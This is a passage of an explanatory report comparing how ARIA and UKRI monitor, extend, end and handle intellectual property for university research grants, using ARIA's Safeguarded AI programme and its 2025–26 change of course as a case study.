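Under ARIA's definitions, a theory project with a good fallback would probably be rated amber for most of its duration. ARIA would rarely have the "high confidence" needed for green before the group found its proof. A counterexample need not lead to a red rating, as long as the group had a worthwhile way to continue.

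Southern Cross's go/no-go decision in month 19 depends on how much money the university raises from other sources. ARIA committed £1.04 million at first and may release up to £3.96 million more. The university must raise £10 million to get the full amount; if it raised half of that, ARIA could release about £1.98 million. The project could therefore stop even if the nozzles worked perfectly, so a university should check whether its go/no-go milestones depend on anything besides the research.

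### How UKRI monitors a grant

UKRI's standard terms contain no quarterly reviews, milestones or ratings. The grant holder reports publications and other results through an online system during the grant and for some years afterwards. UKRI can ask for periodic updates or visit the team, and in exceptional cases it may require a separate final report.

The penalty for not reporting is harsh, considering how little reporting UKRI asks for. UKRI suspends payments on the grant and refuses to consider any new application that names the grant holder as lead or co-lead. A professor who forgot to report on a small grant could therefore hold up an application for a much larger one that they are leading or co-leading with colleagues.

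UKRI lets researchers use the money "in such a manner as to best carry out the research", within the terms of the grant, which includes moving some of it between budget headings. Researchers must consult UKRI about major changes, such as adding or removing a work package, changing the fundamental research question, or failing to get ethical approval. UKRI could respond by replacing or ending the grant.

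If the battery group's theorem turned out to be false, the group could switch to checking whole controllers without asking UKRI, because its research question would be the same. It would have to consult UKRI before dropping batteries to study wind turbines. Under an ARIA contract, the group would need written agreement for either change, unless the milestones already allowed for the switch to checking whole controllers.

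A formal request has to come from the university's research office, not directly from the researcher, according to UKRI's *Requesting a change to your project* (last updated May 2026). UKRI also asks for a request when someone with a particular role on the grant leaves and the university wants to replace them. This seems inconsistent with its guidance on the terms, which lets universities change staffing levels without consultation, so a research office should check before it replaces a named postdoc.

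### Extra time on a UKRI grant

Since April 2026, UKRI has usually limited extensions to six months, except for "people-related" delays. These include parental leave, illness, bereavement, jury service and a move to part-time work. UKRI introduced the limit to improve its forecasting and monitoring and to reduce paperwork.

The limit applies to all extensions combined, so an early delay can use up time that a group needs later. If a group got four extra months because its servers arrived late, and then needed five more to repair a proof, it would normally get only two. UKRI doesn't count extensions it approved before 1 April 2026, so if it approved the four-month extension in March 2026, the group could still ask for all five months.

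UKRI may extend a grant by more than six months in exceptional circumstances, including natural disasters, travel restrictions, and delays to large research infrastructure or export licences. An AI group could argue for a longer extension if a national supercomputer opened late, but probably not if a supplier was slow to deliver the group's own servers. UKRI doesn't list a proof being harder than expected as an exceptional circumstance.

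A university can't ask UKRI to extend a grant just in case something goes wrong. UKRI also won't normally extend one so that a group can finish extra papers, spend leftover money on new work, or keep a postdoc employed until another grant begins. The university has to give one main reason for each request and apply as soon as it knows how much time it needs. If the university applies too close to the end date, UKRI may not process the request in time, and UKRI can't extend a grant that has already ended.

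UKRI's "no-cost" extensions add time but no money, so a group that had already spent its salary budget could get six more months but have no staff to do the work. ARIA's standard conditions set no limit on the length of an extension, and ARIA can increase the grant after a review, but the university has no right to an extension or an increase.

| During the project | ARIA | UKRI standard grant |
|---|---|---|
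| Regular reports | Quarterly progress updates | Results reported online, with other updates if UKRI asks |
| Rating | Red, amber or green | None |
| New method, same question | Written agreement if it changes the agreed activities | Usually no request needed |
| New research question | Written agreement | UKRI must be consulted |
| More time | By signed agreement, with no fixed limit | Normally up to six months in total, or longer for people-related delays |

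### EPSRC's AI research labs

EPSRC has adopted something close to a go/no-go decision for its largest new investment in fundamental AI research. In the original call, UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, EPSRC planned to fund one lab for 18 months, with up to £6 million for research and £1.9 million for doctoral students. The lab would then receive up to £32 million more only if it passed an assessment called a "stage gate".

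EPSRC eventually chose two labs. University College London leads SOFAIR, which is developing open-source AI that can run on widely available hardware. Oxford leads BOLD, which is looking for new ways for AI systems to learn. They will share up to £60 million over six years, according to the government's press release *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* (2026). UKRI is giving each lab about £8 million at first and will release the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026. That leaves up to £44 million, or £22 million each if both labs pass and UKRI divides the money equally. Each lab would then get a third less than the single lab in the original call could have received at that stage.

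The labs also have much more contact with their funder than a group with an ordinary EPSRC grant does. Under the original call, a lab meets EPSRC and DSIT at least monthly until the stage gate. It then sends updates every six months and a full report every year, and EPSRC has a place on its leadership board. UKRI expects to hold larger reviews after about three and five years.

Under the original timetable, a lab would apply for the longer grant after about six months. It might have hired only some of its researchers by then, so the assessors would be judging its plans at least as much as its results. ARIA's first test for TA1.2 placed a similar emphasis on plans, but the teams had twice as long to prepare.

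A lab that fails its EPSRC review is better protected than an ARIA team that fails a go/no-go decision. EPSRC aimed to announce the result by the start of February 2027, and the first grant would run until the end of that October. An unsuccessful lab would have about nine months to finish its work and help its staff find other jobs, while an ARIA team could have as little as 60 days. The labs' doctoral students have even more protection, because a separate six-year grant pays for them whether or not the lab passes.

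The funders also differ in who makes the judgement. EPSRC expected a panel of experts to interview the lab's leaders and review a full proposal, much as it would for a new grant. ARIA makes its go/no-go decisions alone. EPSRC's method is slower and makes the lab write another long application in its first year, but it lets the lab make its case to people who don't run the programme.

### Do milestones suit basic research?

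Critics argue that milestones push researchers towards safe results. A group that has to report every quarter to the organisation that controls its budget may choose a routine proof it can finish in time over a harder one that could take two years. It may also negotiate easy milestones at the start to avoid having to explain a failure. ARIA would then get very little of the high-risk research it exists to fund, even if groups met their milestones.

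ARIA says a team can renegotiate during a project. It expects ambitious research to take unexpected turns and asks teams to discuss delays and changes of direction early. According to ARIA, a team that misses its milestones can keep its funding if it finds another way to contribute to the programme. Regular reviews can also help researchers by making them confront a failing idea sooner. With an ordinary UKRI grant, a group could spend three years on such an idea without anyone from the funder asking about it.

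This answer is convincing for projects that build something for other teams to use. It is weaker for pure theory, because ARIA requires a new direction to serve the programme. If the battery group's failed theorem led it to an important result in an unrelated area of mathematics, ARIA could reasonably refuse to pay for more work on it. EPSRC might also refuse, because the group would be changing its research question, but the new work would not have to fit a programme.

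Renegotiation also depends on trust. A researcher who admits in month six that an idea is failing gives the programme director time to help, but also a reason to cut the grant. ARIA could encourage honesty by promising that a well-documented negative result won't count against a team. For its "opportunity seeds", exploratory awards of £10,000 to £500,000 that last up to three years, it already calls finding out that a good idea isn't feasible "an excellent result", as long as the team used a sound method.

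A theory group in a larger programme could ask for less frequent reviews. Under clause 6.1, the funding letter sets how often they happen, so ARIA could agree to one every six months without changing its standard conditions. The group would still have to send quarterly updates, but it would have longer to work on a difficult proof before ARIA formally reconsidered its funding.

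## How awards end and how Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA and UKRI can each end a university's grant early even if the university has done nothing wrong. ARIA's terms set a notice period and may cover some redundancy costs, while UKRI's do neither. When ARIA redirected Safeguarded AI in 2025 and 2026, it left signed agreements in place. Those who lost out were teams hoping for a second round of funding and applicants who had spent months preparing bids.

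### Ending a grant without fault

Under clause 22.6 of ARIA's Standard Grant Agreement, either side can end all or part of a grant without giving a reason, as long as it gives at least 60 days' written notice. ARIA could therefore stop the battery group's work on proofs and keep paying for its work on controllers. ARIA uses the same clause when a project fails a go/no-go decision, so the project's team also gets at least 60 days' notice.

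UKRI can end a grant at any time, "subject to reasonable notice", under RGC 13.3 of its *Standard terms and conditions of grant*. The terms don't define "reasonable". A university could fairly object to a week's notice on a project with four staff, but it couldn't be sure of getting 60 days.

UKRI's terms give the university no matching right to leave, although UKRI would have little reason to hold an unwilling group to a project. The right is more useful with ARIA, which may ask a group to change its research. A group that dislikes the new direction can leave, but ARIA pays exit costs only if ARIA gives the 60 days' notice. If both sides want to stop, the university would do better to ask ARIA to give the notice.

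### Ending a grant for a breach

ARIA can act faster if there is an "event of default". Under clause 22.1, this happens if the university:

- breaks certain obligations, such as those on data protection, confidentiality, research ethics and unapproved changes to the project, or seriously breaks any other term
- doesn't start work within 30 days of the agreed date, unless ARIA allows more time
- completes remedial work that ARIA required but still doesn't improve
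- takes money from a third party whose activities ARIA thinks are likely to bring the project or ARIA into disrepute
- gives ARIA seriously misleading information, in its application or later
- commits bribery or fraud, or fails to report it
- becomes insolvent
- holds a grant that a court or other authority finds to be an unlawful subsidy
- comes under new control in a way that would harm the project, stop the university from receiving the grant or raise national security concerns.

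ARIA can then suspend the project, reduce the grant or end it immediately. If the university could fix the problem, ARIA must first explain how and give it a reasonable chance to do so.

Version 1.7 added another default, failing to credit ARIA when sharing results. A postdoc who left ARIA's name off a conference poster would technically put the university in default, but could fix the mistake by correcting the poster.

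The disrepute clause is more worrying because it covers money that has nothing to do with the project. It applies to funding for the university as well as for the researchers, so a donation to the law school could count. It also depends on ARIA's opinion and doesn't require that opinion to be reasonable, though the contract does require this when ARIA judges whether a breach is serious. If an AI company that was selling its users' medical records paid for a fellowship in the battery group's department, ARIA could treat the fellowship as a default even if the fellow never worked on batteries. A university with many corporate donors could ask ARIA to limit the clause to money for the project team.

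UKRI's standard terms have no such clause, but they give UKRI a broader general power than ARIA has. Under RGC 2.1, UKRI can suspend, end or recover a grant if the university fails to meet any of the conditions. The terms don't promise the university a chance to fix the problem first, though UKRI may lift a sanction once the university shows that it is complying. Read literally, the terms let UKRI recover a grant because the university had no travel policy, though UKRI is very unlikely to do so. ARIA can demand the whole grant back only in cases of bribery, fraud or unlawful subsidy.

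UKRI's terms also let it end a grant if the grant holder has already won competitive funding for the same project, or if the university proposes a significant change that UKRI doesn't accept. UKRI allows a longer delay at the start than ARIA does, since a grant may lapse only if the project hasn't begun within six months of the planned date. A group that needed three months to recruit its first postdoc would be within UKRI's limit, but should agree a later start with ARIA before signing.

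### What the funder pays afterwards

If ARIA ends a grant by giving 60 days' notice, it also pays the university's "unavoidable costs". These must be reasonable and directly connected with the grant, and the university must prove them and do what it can to reduce them. Under clause 22.12, ARIA's total payments can't exceed the grant's maximum. If ARIA had already paid £570,000 of a £600,000 grant, it would pay at most £30,000 more, even if the university's unavoidable costs were higher.

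Another condition is that ARIA pays only for costs that would not have arisen if the grant had run its full term. This could exclude costs that most people would call unavoidable. If the battery group paid £5,000 to cancel a cloud computing contract, that fee would clearly qualify. But if the group couldn't cancel and owed another £20,000 for computing it no longer needed, ARIA would arguably not have to pay, because the group would have owed the same amount if the project had continued. ARIA may not intend this result, since it would have paid the £20,000 as an ordinary cost of a full-length project. A group should still get ARIA's view in writing before it signs a long contract it can't cancel.

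Large subcontracts carry less risk. The university must ensure that any subcontract over £250,000 ends automatically when ARIA's agreement does.

ARIA normally pays nothing towards the cost of ending someone's employment. Clause 22.13 makes an exception for people the university hired for the project, if the funding letter specifies them and the payment is a normal legal or contractual entitlement. The exception might cover a new postdoc, but not a lecturer who already worked at the university.

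A university therefore has a reason to list its postdocs in the funding letter. But naming them as "key researchers" in the project description lets ARIA end the grant if they leave and ARIA rejects their successors. The university can avoid this risk by listing them in the letter as project staff and not calling them key researchers anywhere.

UKRI accepts no liability for redundancy or other compensation when a university dismisses staff. It may pay for other "outstanding and unavoidable commitments", and will negotiate with the university about contracts and what happens to equipment. UKRI's terms don't contain ARIA's condition about costs that would have arisen anyway. The university might therefore do better under UKRI's terms on the cloud computing contract and under ARIA's on the postdoc's redundancy.

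| | ARIA, version 1.7 | UKRI |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a grant without fault | Either side, with at least 60 days' notice | UKRI, with "reasonable notice" |
| After a breach | Immediate, but with a chance to fix the problem if possible | Suspension, termination or recovery of the grant |
| Late start | Default after 30 days | Grant may lapse after six months |
| Unavoidable costs | Paid if they meet set conditions, within the maximum grant | Paid if UKRI agrees they are necessary |
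| Redundancy | Only for specified staff hired for the project | Not paid |

The postdoc's contract can matter more than any of these terms. Suppose a postdoc costs £55,000 a year and has a right to three months' notice. If the university gave notice on the day it heard from ARIA, it would pay about £4,700 in salary after ARIA's 60 days ran out. If the postdoc instead had the 27-month contract described earlier, and the university couldn't end it early, ARIA would cover only about £9,000 of the £69,000 in salary left after month 12. The university would have to find the other £60,000 or move the postdoc to another project.

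ARIA does not have to pay a university's unavoidable costs if it ends the grant for a breach or because it rejects a replacement for the lead researcher. In the second case it gives only 30 days' notice, so losing the lead researcher can cost a university more than losing the programme director's support.

### How often the funders end grants

Neither funder seems to publish a count of the grants it has ended early. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) reports more than £500 million committed and more than 200 teams. Without knowing how many teams ARIA has stopped, a university can't tell whether the 60-day clause is a remote risk or a routine one. Four of the 22 theory projects that ARIA lists under Safeguarded AI had closed by August 2026, but they may simply have finished.

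ARIA's intentions are better documented. In the same annual report, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, wrote that programme directors need the freedom to stop projects and redirect the money. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), directors usually serve for three years, with a possible extension of two, and this limit pushes them to cut projects that aren't working. An EPSRC programme manager has no comparable stake in whether a particular grant succeeds.

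ARIA seems to try changing a project before closing it. In *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?* (Grove, 2026), Jacques Carolan, who directs ARIA's £69 million programme on brain technologies, says that if the science isn't working, ARIA finds out whether the team is willing to change direction.

Steven Chu, who set up the US energy research agency ARPA-E, told Grove that the agency stopped funding projects that didn't work but didn't hold the failure against researchers who applied again. If ARIA made a similar promise, a lecturer whose project closed after a year could more easily explain the gap in publications.

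### The £18 million competition

The original TA2 was to build the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI. Its AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of a system such as a power grid, and then produce controllers with proofs that they were safe. ARIA planned to give one non-profit organisation the whole task and £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget.

Universities couldn't run TA2 themselves. ARIA thought the work might produce AI that people could misuse, and it didn't expect universities to meet its standards for governance and security. A university could instead create, or help create, a UK non-profit with a separate board and legal structure. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples.

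ARIA first offered to pay some teams to write their bids. In April 2025, it set aside £1 million for up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff. These teams had three and a half months to plan the research and design the organisation that would carry it out. They could discuss their plans with the programme director and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director. Teams that missed the deadline got no money, but they could still submit a short proposal by mid-August and, if ARIA liked it, meet the programme team.

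The main competition opened on 25 June 2025 to all eligible teams, including those that hadn't taken part in the first phase. ARIA asked for a bid of 30 to 50 pages, covering five technical questions and nine about the organisation. Applicants also had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. Ideally, they would have letters from people who had agreed to join if the bid succeeded.

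In one of the technical questions, applicants had to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. ARIA later ended the competition because of that progress.

### Stopping before the deadline

Shortly before bids were due on 1 October 2025, the programme director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, told two colleagues that he would probably choose no team. It hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could withdraw so late. According to an interview with Dalrymple in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Ant Rowstron, then chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, then chief executive.

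Dalrymple's reason was that AI had improved faster than the programme's designers expected. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he had predicted, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, showed the same pattern. He now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the abilities the TA2 team would have spent two years developing, so he thought ARIA would get more from improving the mathematical tools those models could use.

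The forecast looks sound. In its current cybersecurity call, ARIA asks teams to use AI to produce proofs that would otherwise be out of reach, and this doesn't require a specialised TA2 system. A new non-profit would also have needed months to hire staff and secure its computers, while general models kept improving.

It is less clear that ARIA should have stopped before reading the bids. The call had asked applicants how they would use AI to speed up their own research, so some of them may have had a good plan for building on better general models. Dalrymple also thought only that he would "more likely than not" reject everyone, so there was a real chance that he would find a team worth funding. But ARIA would have had to review long bids and interview applicants in November, and the applicants would have waited weeks longer for a probable rejection.

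ARIA did warn in the first-phase call that it might "choose to fund zero teams" if none gave it enough confidence. But that warning was about the quality of the bids, so an applicant could reasonably have read it as a reason to write a better bid, and wouldn't have expected ARIA to drop the whole idea.

### The rest of the programme

ARIA then reviewed TA3. It had planned a second phase that would narrow the work to two to four application areas in July 2026 and produce a working product or pilot in each by the end of 2027. In 2026, ARIA dropped this phase, let the existing projects run to their scheduled end, and offered to consider extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress.

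ARIA also said it changed TA3 because it now considered one of the programme's assumptions false. The programme had assumed that companies might not make the most powerful and dangerous AI openly available. TA3 was meant to demonstrate a safer alternative, in which customers received a narrow system with a safety guarantee instead of a general chatbot. But by 2026 companies were releasing very powerful models, and ARIA decided that protecting computer systems from AI-assisted attacks was more urgent.

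Dalrymple stepped down as programme director after almost three years and became a technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over. When ARIA announced the change, it promised the TA1 teams that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same.

A change of director can put an ARIA project at risk. EPSRC grants hardly face this risk, because the panel has finished its work by the time a grant starts. A university's agreement is with ARIA, so it survives when the director leaves, but the new director may see less value in the project and has the same powers to change or end it. The change of director at Safeguarded AI was a mild case, because Ammann already knew the teams and had helped to decide on the new direction. A successor from outside might have wanted to reconsider every project.

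In May 2026, ARIA published a revised thesis that reduced the programme to two parts, tools and applications, and the applications are now in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a firewall with a machine-checked proof of its security, to protect the internet connections that power grids and water systems rely on. The US defence research agency DARPA had shown about a decade earlier that formal verification could make software much more secure. Kathleen Fisher, who led that work, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

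ARIA ran a first cybersecurity call until 1 July 2026 and has since opened another. Groups can apply at any time, and ARIA reviews applications every quarter. It reserves the right to pause the call, close it early or make no awards in a given quarter, so applicants would do well to write a proposal they could adapt for another funder.

ARIA has also redirected its programme on climate tipping points. Its list of planned spending for mid-2026 includes a second call, worth £13.45 million, to "pivot funding" in that programme (ARIA, 2026). Rapid progress in AI explains the change to TA2, but ARIA evidently expects to change direction in slower-moving fields too.

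### What each group kept and lost

**Teams with signed agreements** kept their money. They include the ARIA theory teams, most of them at universities, and the nine TA3 teams, which could finish their projects as planned. ARIA could have ended all these agreements with 60 days' notice. Its decision not to is the best evidence so far of how it treats universities when its plans change.

Their research still became less certain. Under ARIA's original schedule, the TA2 organisation would approve the requirements for the programme's software in May 2026 and take over its maintenance in August or September 2027. Without TA2, the software teams lost a major user and the organisation that was going to maintain their code. A theory group can also be paid in full without anyone building the system its mathematics was meant for.

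**Teams hoping for follow-on money** lost the chance to compete for TA3's second phase. Many would have missed out anyway, because ARIA had planned to keep only two to four application areas. At least two of the nine teams, Birmingham and the company HASH, appear to have received extensions, so the number that continued may be close to what ARIA first intended. However, ARIA chose them privately instead of through an open call.

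The other TA3 teams had little time to adjust. A 15-month university project that began soon after ARIA signed the award would have ended between March and May 2026, and ARIA did not announce the end of the second phase before January. That team would have had at most about five months' warning, less than the 26 weeks EPSRC allows for a decision on an application.

Applicants preparing TA2 bids had been promised only a fair hearing, but they lost the most relative to what they were promised. Those in the first phase had ARIA's money for the work, up to £200,000 each if five teams shared the £1 million equally. An unfunded team that put the same effort into its bid would have used between three and a half and seven months of staff time, or £16,000 to £32,000 in salaries at £55,000 a year per person.

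Unfunded applicants may also find it harder to win support from donors and researchers next time. To meet ARIA's requirements, a university would have had to persuade donors to pledge £3.6 million, and researchers to say they would leave their jobs, for an organisation that didn't yet exist. ARIA could have reimbursed the unfunded teams for part of their costs, since it had changed its plans. Some of the work may still be useful, because ARIA let applicants publish their answers to its questions about governance.

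Universities as a whole lost less than £18 million from the cancellation, because no university could have held that grant directly. They can apply for the cybersecurity money in their own name. If ARIA is using some of the £18 million for that call, the change has opened part of the budget to universities for the first time.

### Hiring on ARIA's timetable

Universities can object that they can't hire people for a programme that changes this quickly. Recruiting a postdoc often takes several months, and the candidate may have to move city or country. ARIA decided to cancel about six months after its first call for TA2. A department that had started recruiting in the hope of winning would have had to withdraw any offers it had made.

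The objection is weaker for a university that hires only after signing an agreement, and only for the agreement's length. ARIA honoured those agreements in Safeguarded AI. But most researchers won't accept a 15-month post without some hope of an extension, so universities have to recruit partly on the prospect of a second phase that ARIA hasn't promised. In Safeguarded AI, the short awards did more harm than the 60-day clause, which ARIA doesn't appear to have used when it changed course.

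ARIA can fairly reply that continuing would also have hurt researchers. A postdoc who spent two years building an AI system that a general-purpose model could replace would have had little to show for it, and taxpayers would have paid for the system. A programme about AI has to respond to progress in AI, which in late 2025 meant changing plans within months.

ARIA could reconcile the two fairly cheaply by promising university teams six months' salary for their postdocs if it cancels a planned second phase. For two postdocs in each of the five TA3 projects that universities won, this would have cost about £275,000 before overheads, less than half of one per cent of the programme's budget. ARIA would still have been free to change direction, and the postdocs would have had time to find other work. EPSRC's two new AI labs already have similar protection if they fail their review.

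A group can also ask ARIA for better terms in paragraph 5 of the funding letter, such as 120 days' notice instead of 60, or a commitment to tell the team at least six months before the grant ends whether it will offer more money. A promise about timing is probably easier to get than a promise of money, because it doesn't commit ARIA to funding anything.

### When UKRI changes its plans

UKRI also changes course, though usually for different reasons. Grove reported that several research councils paused funding streams early in 2026 while UKRI reorganised its budget into three "buckets". The councils were waiting to find out how much they could spend on each kind of research and on which government priorities, rather than responding to a scientific development.

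The council pauses affected many more people than ARIA's cancellation did. TA2 was a single competition with room for only one winner, while a paused council scheme can hold up researchers across a whole field. A lecturer whose contract depended on winning a first grant in 2026 might have done better with an open ARIA call than with a paused council scheme.

Grants that had already begun were safer, but not completely safe. Grove wrote that promising projects faced disruption and possible termination, but didn't name one that UKRI had ended. UKRI can terminate grants, and it can also vary their value when its own funding changes, so a Treasury cut could in principle reduce every running grant at once. ARIA's agreements have no such clause, though ARIA could use its 60-day notice to achieve much the same thing.

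The Alan Turing Institute, which EPSRC funds, has been redirected at least as much as Safeguarded AI. The institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, has received £200 million since 2015. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, said it would keep its funding only if it made national security one of three priorities. The institute also moved to cut dozens of jobs and scrap research projects. ARIA had presented the institute as a model for universities that wanted to bid for TA2, but the institute's separate legal structure didn't protect it from a change in government priorities.

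A minister forced that change, whereas a programme director and two executives made the decision on TA2. ARIA's founding Act limits ministers' involvement, so its researchers have some protection from political redirection but very little from a director who changes their mind. A group with an ordinary EPSRC grant has reasonable protection from both once payments have started.

The two kinds of disruption also affect rejected applicants differently. A group affected by a council's pause has usually written a proposal around its own research question, and can submit it when the scheme reopens or send it elsewhere. A TA2 applicant had designed an entire organisation for one competition, including a board, donors and a security plan, and was unlikely to find another funder looking for the same thing.

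## Who owns, licenses and publishes the results

Under both funders' terms, the university normally owns what its researchers produce. ARIA adds conditions on who gets the first chance to license the results, how large a stake the university can take in a spin-out company, and what foreign companies pay. ARIA requires open release in the parts of Safeguarded AI that build mathematical tools, so most of those conditions have little effect there.

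### Ownership and the duties that come with it

Clause 15.3 of ARIA's Standard Grant Agreement gives the university all the foreground IP, unless the university's policy lets individual researchers own what they create. Background IP stays with its existing owner. Version 1.7, which ARIA used for Southern Cross University, also lets a university agree that a subcontractor will own some of the results, and confirms that students own the copyright in their theses.

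A university that transfers a patent to its technology transfer office, which handles its patents and licences, must bind that office to ARIA's terms. If the office then transfers the patent to a spin-out, it must bind the spin-out too. Clause 15.1 forbids "artificial means" of avoiding the terms, such as routing a deal through a shell company.

A spin-out that owned the patent would inherit duties that, read literally, include ARIA's limits on licence fees. On that reading, it couldn't charge its own licensees an upfront payment. ARIA is very unlikely to have intended this. A university can avoid the problem by licensing the patent to the spin-out, because the clause passes on the full set of duties only when ownership changes.

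Under RGC 12 of UKRI's *Terms and conditions of fEC grants*, whoever generates the results owns them. UKRI reserves the right to keep ownership in individual cases, which a group can check by looking for a special condition in its grant. If there is none, the university can negotiate its own deals without the limits on equity and royalties that ARIA imposes.

### The inventor's first chance to negotiate

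Suppose a postdoc in the battery group wants to start a company, and an established battery manufacturer also wants to license the group's controller. Under clause 15.9, the university must let the postdoc negotiate on reasonable terms before it opens talks with the manufacturer. The university doesn't have to reach a deal with the postdoc, and if the talks fail, it can turn to the manufacturer. The clause doesn't specify how long the university must try first.

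The clause covers any "active participant" in the project, so a software engineer who isn't a named inventor can use it. But it applies only once the person has expressed an interest. A postdoc thinking of starting a company should therefore tell the university in writing before a large company makes an offer.

The clause doesn't help researchers who compete with each other. If the lecturer and the postdoc wanted to start rival companies, the university could negotiate with either first. If the lecturer already held shares in the manufacturer, the university could also approach the manufacturer before approaching the postdoc, because the clause delays talks only with businesses in which no participant has a stake.

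### A 10% stake or a capped royalty

When a university licenses or transfers foreground IP to a spin-out, ARIA lets the university take either up to 10% of the company before outside investment or a royalty within fixed limits, but not both. ARIA justifies the restriction by saying it has already paid the full cost of the research.

The university's 10% stake shrinks as the company raises money. Suppose the university holds 100,000 of a spin-out's 1 million shares, and investors pay £2 million for 20% of the enlarged company. The company issues 250,000 new shares at £8 each, so the university's stake falls to 8%, worth £800,000. If a second round also sold 20% of the enlarged company, the stake would fall to 6.4%.

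The university can't demand special rights to protect its stake, but it can invest cash on the same terms as everyone else. In the first round, it could stay at 10% by buying 25,000 of the new shares for £200,000.

If the university chooses a royalty instead, it can't charge upfront payments, annual fees or minimum royalties. The royalty applies only to sales above a total of £50 million, and the maximum rate is 0.5% of net sales for low-margin products, 1% for medium-margin ones and 2% for high-margin ones. A software spin-out would probably count as high-margin. At the maximum rate, it would owe the university £200,000 once its total sales reached £60 million, and a total of £800,000 once they reached £90 million.

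Most universities would probably prefer the shares, because few spin-outs ever reach £50 million in sales. The advantage of a royalty is that the university gets paid without having to find a buyer for its stake.

A university can take more than 10% if it also contributes background IP, or facilities and support unconnected with the project. For example, if the battery spin-out relied on a proof checker the group wrote before the project, the university could take extra shares. These must reflect what the university contributed, but ARIA gives no method for calculating them. The group should keep a dated copy of its existing software on the day the project starts.

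The cap also counts shares held by any "connected person", a term that version 1.6 doesn't define. The term presumably includes the university's own investment fund. Counting the lecturer's personal shares would make little sense, since ARIA wants founders to keep more of their companies, but the university should confirm this before anyone divides up the shares.

### How tight is the cap?

For an AI group, the cap is close to existing advice to universities. Irene Tracey and Andrew Williamson's 2023 government-commissioned review of university spin-outs recommended that universities take stakes of 10% or less in companies that depend less on patents, such as many software firms, and 10% to 25% in life sciences companies.

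The cap could cost a university more in a field such as medicine, which ARIA included in TA3. A university that would otherwise have taken 20% would hold 16% after the investment round described above, worth £1.6 million instead of £800,000. But on a project costing £600,000, ARIA pays £120,000 more than UKRI would. The larger stake would be worth more than the extra funding only if the project had a better than 15% chance of producing a company of that value, and few research projects do.

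A technology transfer office could object that this calculation covers one project at a time. The office pays for lawyers and patents on many inventions that never earn anything, and relies on a few successes to cover the bill. ARIA reduces the bill by funding reasonable patent costs relevant to the project. However, a patent can last 20 years, while most university awards in Safeguarded AI lasted less than two, so the university would have to pay most of the renewal fees itself.

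Founders have the better argument when the university contributed mainly the research, because ARIA has already paid for that. The office's case is stronger if it has spent years finding customers and managers for the company. The exception for independent support lets it take extra equity for that work if it can show that the work was separate from ARIA's project.

### A £1 million licence to a US firm

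A university can license results abroad without ARIA's consent, but it must collect an extra 25% of whatever a non-UK company pays it and pass that on to ARIA. For a £1 million licence to a US firm, the university would need to plan for a £250,000 fee.

| Deal | US firm pays | University keeps | ARIA receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million, with the fee on top | £1,250,000 | £1,000,000 | £250,000 |
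| £1 million, including the fee | £1,000,000 | £800,000 | £200,000 |
| £1 million, but the university forgot the fee | £1,000,000 | £750,000 | £250,000 |

If the US firm would pay no more than £1 million in total, the university would be better off accepting £850,000 from a UK firm. ARIA calls the charge a "small royalty fee" in its guidance. It is small as a share of the product's sales, since it would raise a 2% royalty to 2.5%, but a firm negotiating a large upfront payment will notice it.

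Whether a company counts as British depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters and principal establishment. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent, Alphabet, is in California, so a licence to Google DeepMind would incur the fee. A spin-out that set up a US-registered parent to attract investors might still count as British if the parent's headquarters and principal establishment stayed in the UK.

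The fee also applies if a British licensee later comes under foreign ownership. If a US company bought the battery spin-out, for instance, the university would owe ARIA a fee on the royalties it received from then on. It is less clear whether the university would owe a fee on the sale of its shares. If it sold its 8% for £800,000 as part of the takeover, ARIA could argue that the university owed it £200,000, because the definition of the fee includes shares and "exit fees". The university could reply that it had sold the shares while the spin-out was still British.

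ARIA supplies a model clause for collecting the fee but warns that it doesn't suit the outright sale of a patent for a lump sum, because the university may have to pay more if the patent later passes to a foreign owner. A university selling a patent this way should require the buyer to report any such transfer and cover the fee.

The £1 million licence may not be allowed. Clause 16.9 bans upfront payments, and it applies to a licence to "any third party" as well as to a start-up. Yet clause 16.4 lists upfront payments among the income on which a foreign licensee pays the fee. The ban appears under the heading "Spin-outs", which suggests that ARIA meant it only for new companies, but under clause 30.2 headings don't affect the meaning of the agreement.

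On the strict reading, the US firm could pay only the capped royalty, so the university would not receive £1 million until the firm had sold £100 million of a high-margin product. ARIA probably doesn't intend this, since it also tells universities to exploit their results commercially. A university that expects to license its work to established companies should ask for a sentence in paragraph 5 of the funding letter limiting clause 16.9 to start-ups.

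The university must also consider the National Security and Investment Act 2021 before it licenses or transfers results. ARIA encourages universities to notify the government voluntarily if a deal, such as a licence for software that controls grid batteries, might raise national security concerns.

### Government prices and unused results

Government bodies must be able to buy products based on the results at prices no higher than any other customer pays for the same quantity. If the battery spin-out sold 100 licences to an energy company at £10,000 each, it couldn't charge a government department more than £10,000 per licence for 100 licences. It could charge more per licence if the department wanted only one.

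If the spin-out gave its first customer a single free trial licence, a department could argue that it was entitled to one on the same terms. The spin-out could protect itself by limiting the trial to three months and describing it as a test, so that it differed from the product it later sold.

According to ARIA, companies that sign its research contract must give government bodies a discount until the discounts add up to a capped amount of ARIA's costs. This is stricter than the duty on universities, which only have to match their best price.

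ARIA expects a university to commercialise results where it can, following an exploitation plan if they have agreed one. If the university decides not to, it can ask ARIA to take over, and ARIA may then ask for the IP to be transferred. The university would keep a licence to use the results in research. It must also give ARIA at least 30 days' notice before abandoning a patent, so that ARIA can offer to pay the renewal fees or ask to take over the patent. The university does not have to agree to a transfer in either case.

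### Open release in the mathematical tools

Most university teams in Safeguarded AI work on theory, where the rules are quite different. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) required theory projects to release their work openly. ARIA repeated the requirements in its 2025 call for TA1.2 and TA1.3:

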